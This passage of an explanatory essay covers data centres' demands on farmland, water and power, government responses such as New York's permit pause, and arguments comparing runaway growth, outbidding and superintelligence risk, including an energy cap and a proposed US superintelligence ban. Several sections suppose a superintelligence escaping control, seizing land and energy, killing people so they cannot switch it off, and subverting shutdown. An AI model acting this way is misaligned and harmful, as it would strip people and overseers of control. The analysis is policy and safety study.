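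Farmers who own land that developers want can become rich by selling it. Tenants, who farm nearly 40% of American farmland, may lose their fields. Neighbours who want to keep farming can face higher property taxes as local land values rise. But rents for American cropland as a whole have not risen faster than pay since 2000, so this pressure has not spread far from the places developers want.

Farmers in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Telangana say they are under pressure to give up rice fields and mango orchards for data centres, according to The Nation Thailand. If they are right, this is closer to seizure than to a sale to the highest bidder.

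### Water in dry places

Data centres accounted for about 0.3% of the public water supply in the contiguous United States in 2023, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Their annual water use may grow from about 17 billion gallons that year to as much as 73 billion in 2028. American farmers used about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation in 2015, so even the higher figure equals about 15 hours of irrigation at that rate.

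A Guardian analysis, which Mother Jones republished, found that 517 of 809 planned American data centres (64%) are in places that had been in drought over the past year. More than 60% of the contiguous United States was in drought at the time, so sites chosen at random would have given much the same result. This suggests that developers pay little attention to drought rather than seeking out dry land. Albert Cho of the water company Xylem says that water tends not to be the main consideration when developers choose a site.

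Data centres' water use can cause serious problems for their neighbours. A large one may use up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of up to 50,000 people. Where several draw on the same aquifer, the water table can fall, and farmers must then pay for deeper wells. In Georgia, some residents had trouble with their wells after a data centre was built nearby, though that does not prove the data centre was the cause. Sydney expects data centres to take a quarter of its water by 2035, and the strain on supply has already delayed some housing projects, The Nation Thailand reports.

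Replacing a farm with a data centre can also save water. Meta says its Hyperion site in Louisiana will draw up to a billion gallons a year from an aquifer that farmers now use, and that farming the same land would take more. The site covers about 3,650 acres, so a billion gallons would cover it 10 inches deep. American farmers typically apply about 18 inches a year to irrigated fields, so the claim is plausible if the land would otherwise have needed irrigation. Meta's figure leaves out the water for the ten gas-fired power plants that will supply the site.

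Companies can cut their water use by pumping the same coolant round a closed loop instead of letting water evaporate, but closed loops need more electricity. If that electricity comes from gas or coal, the water used by the power station may offset some of the saving. Solar and wind power avoid most of this problem but take up more land.

### How governments decide who comes first

If governments let scarce power or water go to the highest bidder, data centres will usually outbid other users. Several governments have now intervened, with quite different rules.

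New York has paused state environmental permits for large new data centres while it writes its rules. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of July 14, 2026, the first statewide one of its kind, covers data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. She cited utility bills and the depletion of natural resources. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* reports that developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW to the state's grid, roughly two thirds of the state's average use. The pause should last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that it ends only when the state finishes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline. Data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine or education are exempt.

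Denmark's grid operator suspended new connections after requests grew to several times what the system could support. Data centres made up nearly a quarter of the queue, and the government now wants to connect homes and other businesses first, whatever data centres offer to pay. This is the most direct way to protect people in a shortage, though it does not end the shortage.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has instead promised a law that would make large data centres supply or underwrite new power generation and minimise their water use. Like the Irish conditions, this would let data centres expand as long as they provide their own electricity. This approach works well while there is plenty of land for new solar and wind farms.

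The American federal government has relied mostly on companies' promises. In March 2026 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways of making such companies pay. This is much weaker than requiring regulators to charge them, but a unanimous vote is unusual in Congress.

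Voters have opposed data centres more strongly than their governments have. On November 3, 2026, they chose to restrict or ban them in 40 of 41 local ballots, according to World Journal's *數據中心推高電價？*. These places presumably held votes because opposition was already strong, so the results do not show what Americans in general think. In April of that year, Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium because it made no exception for a project that local people wanted at a former paper mill.

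### What present growth implies for the long run

Data centres are still small, but they are growing fast. Going from 485 TWh to 1,000 TWh in five years would require their electricity use to grow by about 15.6% a year. If that rate continued, they would use as much power as all human bodies by about 2044 and as much as all of today's technology by about 2066. Their waste heat would reach the six-kelvin level around 2109. These dates are not a forecast, since the IEA already sees shortages of chips, memory, turbines and grid connections slowing construction. But they show why critics of unbounded growth and people who look at current land use can both have their numbers right.

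The shortages fit Noah Smith's argument that scarce computing protects people for a time. Investors are also spending heavily to end the shortages, as Newman would expect. The IEA thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its current projections.

Data centres also offer an early test of Jedlička's prediction that competition for resources leads people to defend themselves. People do defend themselves, and they often succeed because companies still need permits and grid connections. Avoiding these requirements is part of the appeal of putting data centres in orbit. Events in New York and Denmark cannot show whether voters would still win at the later stage that Kulveit and colleagues fear, when governments no longer need voters. These events also do not show how a superintelligence would behave, because people chose all of these sites and can still close them.

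A vote also protects only people who live where the decision is made, as the biofuel boom showed. Households in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio already help pay for grid upgrades that serve data centres in Virginia, where they cannot vote.

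## How the growth argument differs from the runaway-optimiser argument

Data centres take land and power because companies want more computing. This doesn't require any machine to disobey people. A superintelligence that covered the same land with its own machines might do similar damage, but preventing that would take different measures.

The growth argument combines the physical-limits and outbidding arguments. In it, people and companies keep using more resources until the planet overheats or the poor cannot afford food. In the runaway-optimiser argument, a system, usually a superintelligence, keeps pushing one goal further and nobody can stop it. Selection can lead to either outcome, because it favours whatever multiplies fastest.

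| | Physical limits | Outbidding | Superintelligence | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the taking | Total energy use keeps growing | Owners of machines can pay more than other people | An AI pursues a goal that gives no weight to people | Machines and institutions that take more spread faster |
| Whether an agent must intend it | No | Buyers intend to get the land, but not to starve anyone | The AI must choose to take resources, but need not be hostile | No |
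| Whether people still hold power | Yes | Yes, though mostly the owners | No | At first, but less and less |
| What runs short first | Land if the power is solar, otherwise a tolerable climate | Affordable food for people without property | Probably land and energy near the AI's first factories | People's influence, then a habitable environment |
| How long it takes | About 315 years at 2% growth, or 9 if energy use doubles yearly | Already happens in single places; decades for whole economies | Perhaps a few years after the AI escapes control | Decades to centuries |
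| What would stop it | A limit on the heat people release on Earth | A secure share of land, energy or income for everyone | Alignment, or not building the AI | Catching and stopping the fastest growers early |

Whether people still hold power matters most when choosing a remedy. A government can order companies to stop growing, but nobody can give orders to a superintelligence that has already taken control, so measures against it have to work before anyone builds it. Measures against growth can wait until harm begins to show, unless the number of machines is doubling every year.

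### Companies as runaway optimisers

In December 2017 two science-fiction writers argued that runaway optimisers already exist. Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI behaved like a technology start-up, which grows as fast as it can and tries to destroy its competitors. Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs.

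A company's managers may love forests, but those who put forests ahead of profit tend to lose their jobs. A company that puts forests first may go bankrupt or be bought by a rival. Stross concludes that companies share an unstated goal of bringing in revenue, whatever they sell. Nobody has to choose this goal, and it has no upper limit.

The comparison works better for a whole industry than for one firm. Stross describes how car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers depend on each other and press for laws that suit them. Cities have spread out to make room for cars, and about 1.25 million people a year die on the roads, though nobody in the industry wants them to. Such an industry meets four of the five premises of the superintelligence argument: its goal is not human welfare, more resources help it, it always has a use for more, and people need some of those resources. It does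 not meet the fifth premise, that people cannot stop it.

Chiang also used the comparison to cast doubt on superintelligence. He thought a truly intelligent machine would have "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea. He suspected that technologists imagine machines without it because they are used to companies without it. But companies are an awkward example for him, because they are full of people capable of insight, and he says himself that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Evidently a system can lack insight even when its parts have it.

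*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Scott Alexander, Slate Star Codex, 2018) makes a similar point about Facebook, whose staff know that people value offline friendships but have no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander accepts that companies and AIs may both be non-human optimisers, and objects only to treating the similarity as evidence that AI is harmless. A fusion power station would resemble a star, but that is no reason to think nobody will ever build one.

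The usual reply to Chiang and Stross is that companies depend on people. They need workers, who can refuse to work; customers, who can go elsewhere; and courts, which enforce their contracts. Chiang concedes that corporations "don't operate autonomously". Companies also don't last forever. Stross says the typical large American company lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20, although another company often takes over its factories and keeps them running.

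These checks work, but unevenly. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies then did the work.

If machines could do every job, companies would need people much less. Stross observes that companies keep each worker only while that person does the job more efficiently than software. Bernie Sanders, a US senator, noted in The Atlantic that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has already called for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. Such companies could sell to each other's machines instead of to human customers. Courts and police could still restrain these companies, but perhaps not for long if governments also stopped needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this process.

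The Decoder reports that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, say automating everything would be dangerous. They expect people to keep "deciding what is worth doing". That would protect people only if companies could not skip the human decision to save time.

Human shareholders might be the last people with any control over such a company, but they can still direct it as long as they can replace its board. If AI systems came to own the shares as well, and the state no longer answered to people, the economy would closely resemble a runaway optimiser, except that it would consist of many companies instead of one agent. A single superintelligence that came to care about people could stop expanding at once, whereas a company that stopped alone would risk losing out to the others.

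### An obedient AI whose owners want endless growth

Suppose 100 owners each have a fleet of robots and computers that obeys them perfectly, and each owner wants to be the richest. The machines multiply because their owners ask them to. This happens even though no machine seizes anything or resists being switched off, as people fear an indifferent superintelligence would.

Each owner has a reason to continue even after growth has begun to harm all of them. If another power station brings its owner a benefit b and does damage h, spread evenly over N owners, its owner gains by building it whenever

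b > h/N

With 100 owners, a power station can be worth building even if it does nearly 100 times as much damage as good. This calculation excludes damage to everyone else.

Bitcoin mining is a small example of this kind of race. Computers compete to solve puzzles, and the network pays the winners in new coins. The network makes the puzzles harder as more computers join, so the number of coins it issues stays about the same. Each miner gains by adding machines, but together they just use more electricity, now over 100 terawatt-hours a year. The machines do exactly what their owners want. Miners stop adding machines when the electricity costs more than the coins are worth, so a race like this can continue for ever only if the prize keeps growing.

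A single owner would bear the whole of h and would probably stop before the heat became dangerous, but that would protect only what the owner needs. People who had exchanged their bodies for ones that run on electricity, for example, might not mind losing farmland or a cool climate. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman sees two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong: people could lose control of it, or one person or company could use it to impose a worldview on everyone else.

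Whether an AI that ruins the planet for its owners is aligned depends on whose wishes count. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole might refuse to build over farmland that people needed, but its owner could then buy a more compliant one. Aligning some AIs with humanity would therefore not be enough unless the law also kept compliant ones off the market. Obedient AIs could make it easier to agree on limits, for instance by checking every owner's energy use, but the owners would first have to want an agreement.

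### An indifferent AI under an energy cap

Suppose that governments permanently cap technology's energy use at 20 terawatts, and that a superintelligence with no concern for people takes control but stays within the cap. Waste heat would remain trivial, and solar panels supplying that much power would take up little land, so much of the biosphere might survive.

Even if total energy use stayed the same, a runaway AI could starve people by diverting the energy used to produce their food. Making the ammonia for the fertiliser that feeds roughly half the world takes about 0.4 terawatts. If the AI used that power for its computers instead, it could run about seven times as many data centres as exist today, and billions of people would go hungry. Killing people so that they could not switch it off might take even less energy.

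This case assumes that the cap holds, although a real superintelligence could probably ignore it. Even then, a limit that keeps the planet cool would not protect people from a system whose goals do not include their survival.

### Which danger deserves attention

Some critics think talk of human extinction distracts from harm companies are doing now. In a 2024 paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle", the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres trace the aim of building AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, More's Extropianism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that AGI developers use the language of safety to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

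In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Gebru, Emily Bender and others had asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, who may lose their islands to the sea, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English-language models. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, contrasts the utopia that AI companies promise with the vast sums they want for building it.

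The history of an idea does not show whether a forecast is right, and the movements in the bundle disagree with each other. Max More wanted endless growth, while Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. But Gebru and Torres are right that a company can use a distant danger to look responsible while it avoids questions about its water use or its effect on electricity bills.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that catastrophic risks distract people from immediate harms, in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made people worry more about those risks but no less about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public's worries, but weaker evidence about politicians and research funders, who have limited time and money to divide.

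Others see no need to choose between worrying about companies and worrying about AI. Some readers of Slate Star Codex suggested doing both in response to the quarrel over Chiang's essay, and Sanders does. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he proposed a moratorium on new data centres earlier in 2026. He later proposed a ban on superintelligence. In The Atlantic he blamed transhumanism for technology leaders' willingness to let machines replace people, which is close to Gebru and Torres's complaint, but he also treated AI as a threat to human existence.

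In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes warns against merging these causes. Voters who restricted data centres in November 2026 were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, not about AI research.

Both concerns support limits on scale. Fewer data centres would use less electricity and also slow the training of large models. But an environmental limit might not stop a dangerous AI that ran on little power, and harmless machines could cover whole provinces without breaking a safety limit.

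### Caps on energy use

A cap on energy use is the most direct answer to the physical-limits argument. By the simple heat balance, waste heat of 0.33 W per square metre, roughly eight times today's amount, would cause about 0.1 K of warming, though climate feedbacks could more than double that. Energy use would reach this level in a little over a century at 2% annual growth, but in three years if it doubled every year. The cap could exempt energy used in space, so growth could continue there. It could also exempt most solar power on the ground, which adds little heat, but governments would then need a separate limit on land use.

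The European Union has something close to a cap. A 2023 directive requires its members to cut their combined final energy use to 763 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2030, an average of about one terawatt. It does not ration individual users, and companies can move energy-intensive work abroad, so a cap would have to cover the whole world to prevent overheating. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, for example, roughly halved the network's computing power, but miners set up elsewhere and it recovered within about six months.

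A cap on energy could make outbidding worse. When the energy supply cannot grow, anyone who wants more has to get it from someone else, and the owners of machines can usually pay the most. Governments could give everyone an equal share that nobody may sell, much like the inalienable land and energy rights Korinek and Stiglitz suggest. Under a cap of 20 terawatts, each person's share would be 2.5 kW.

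It would also slow selection among machines, because they cannot multiply without energy. Large power stations are also hard to hide. It would not stop toxic side effects or keep governments dependent on their citizens. Its limit on AI capability would weaken quickly. If the energy needed for a given AI task keeps falling tenfold a year, the same electricity will do a thousand times as much work after three years.

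### Agreed limits on AI capability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Under their two principles, the limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September, at a cost to its business. Shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind when they pause work.

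Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a measure, alongside other tests. It shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one at position i. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum permitted perplexity.

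If companies kept to such limits, no system would become strong enough to take everything, which would answer much of the superintelligence argument. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the limits even for perfectly aligned systems, which might still slip beyond human control. But perplexity measures a single model, not how many copies of it are running, and many copies of a permitted model might together do what one forbidden model could. Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

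Limits on capability would hardly affect the growth argument. Robots that only match human workers could double an economy every year, and their owners could outbid everyone else for land. Altman and Brockman also don't propose a final ceiling. Altman says that "pacing" does not mean stopping, so capability could still grow without bound, only more slowly. Because the limits would rise with human abilities, people who enhanced themselves could also loosen the limits for everyone. Machines that met the agreed standard might then be far beyond the understanding of unenhanced humans, so any agreement would have to specify whose abilities count.

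The limits could weaken selection if companies had to show, before making their systems more capable, that they could still monitor them. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on this. The requirement would help people notice harmful variants early, but it would not give institutions a reason to keep serving people who were no longer needed.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the United States in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department could order companies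 to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or disable them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The ban would answer the superintelligence argument if governments could enforce it everywhere. Casar is also concerned about human misuse, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him on superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". The ban would therefore cover a superintelligence that obeys people as well as one that is indifferent to them.

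The word "match" also makes the bill somewhat effective against outbidding. The steepest falls in wages that economists predict depend on machines that can do every job, and such machines would need roughly human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. But Common Dreams gives a narrower definition that covers only AI exceeding human performance in most domains. Machines equal to people would then be legal, and in Korinek's model such machines can displace people if they cost less to maintain. Even under the broader wording, companies might replace most workers with specialised systems that are each good at one job.

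Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill includes no limit on energy use, land or the number of machines, so the physical-limits argument would still apply. According to Landes, the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training with that many operations takes roughly 10 gigawatt-hours, which the world uses in about two seconds. This assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that the chip and its share of the equipment use somewhat over a kilowatt. Companies could still build any number of robots and data centres to run models below the threshold.

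The bill would do more against selection. Casar says it targets AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, and the department would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. These measures resemble the central control over reproduction that Müller and colleagues want. Institutions could still come to depend less on people, since many permitted systems could take over parts of the work.

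Critics of the bill object to its definitions and its reach. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a serious problem for a criminal law, though Congress could narrow the wording. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause lasting years, but considers a permanent ban by one country excessive (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026).

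The bill was still in committee in November, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. When he introduced it, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The bill would make it American policy to seek similar bans abroad through agreements and export controls. Without such bans, a superintelligence built in another country could still take resources from Americans.
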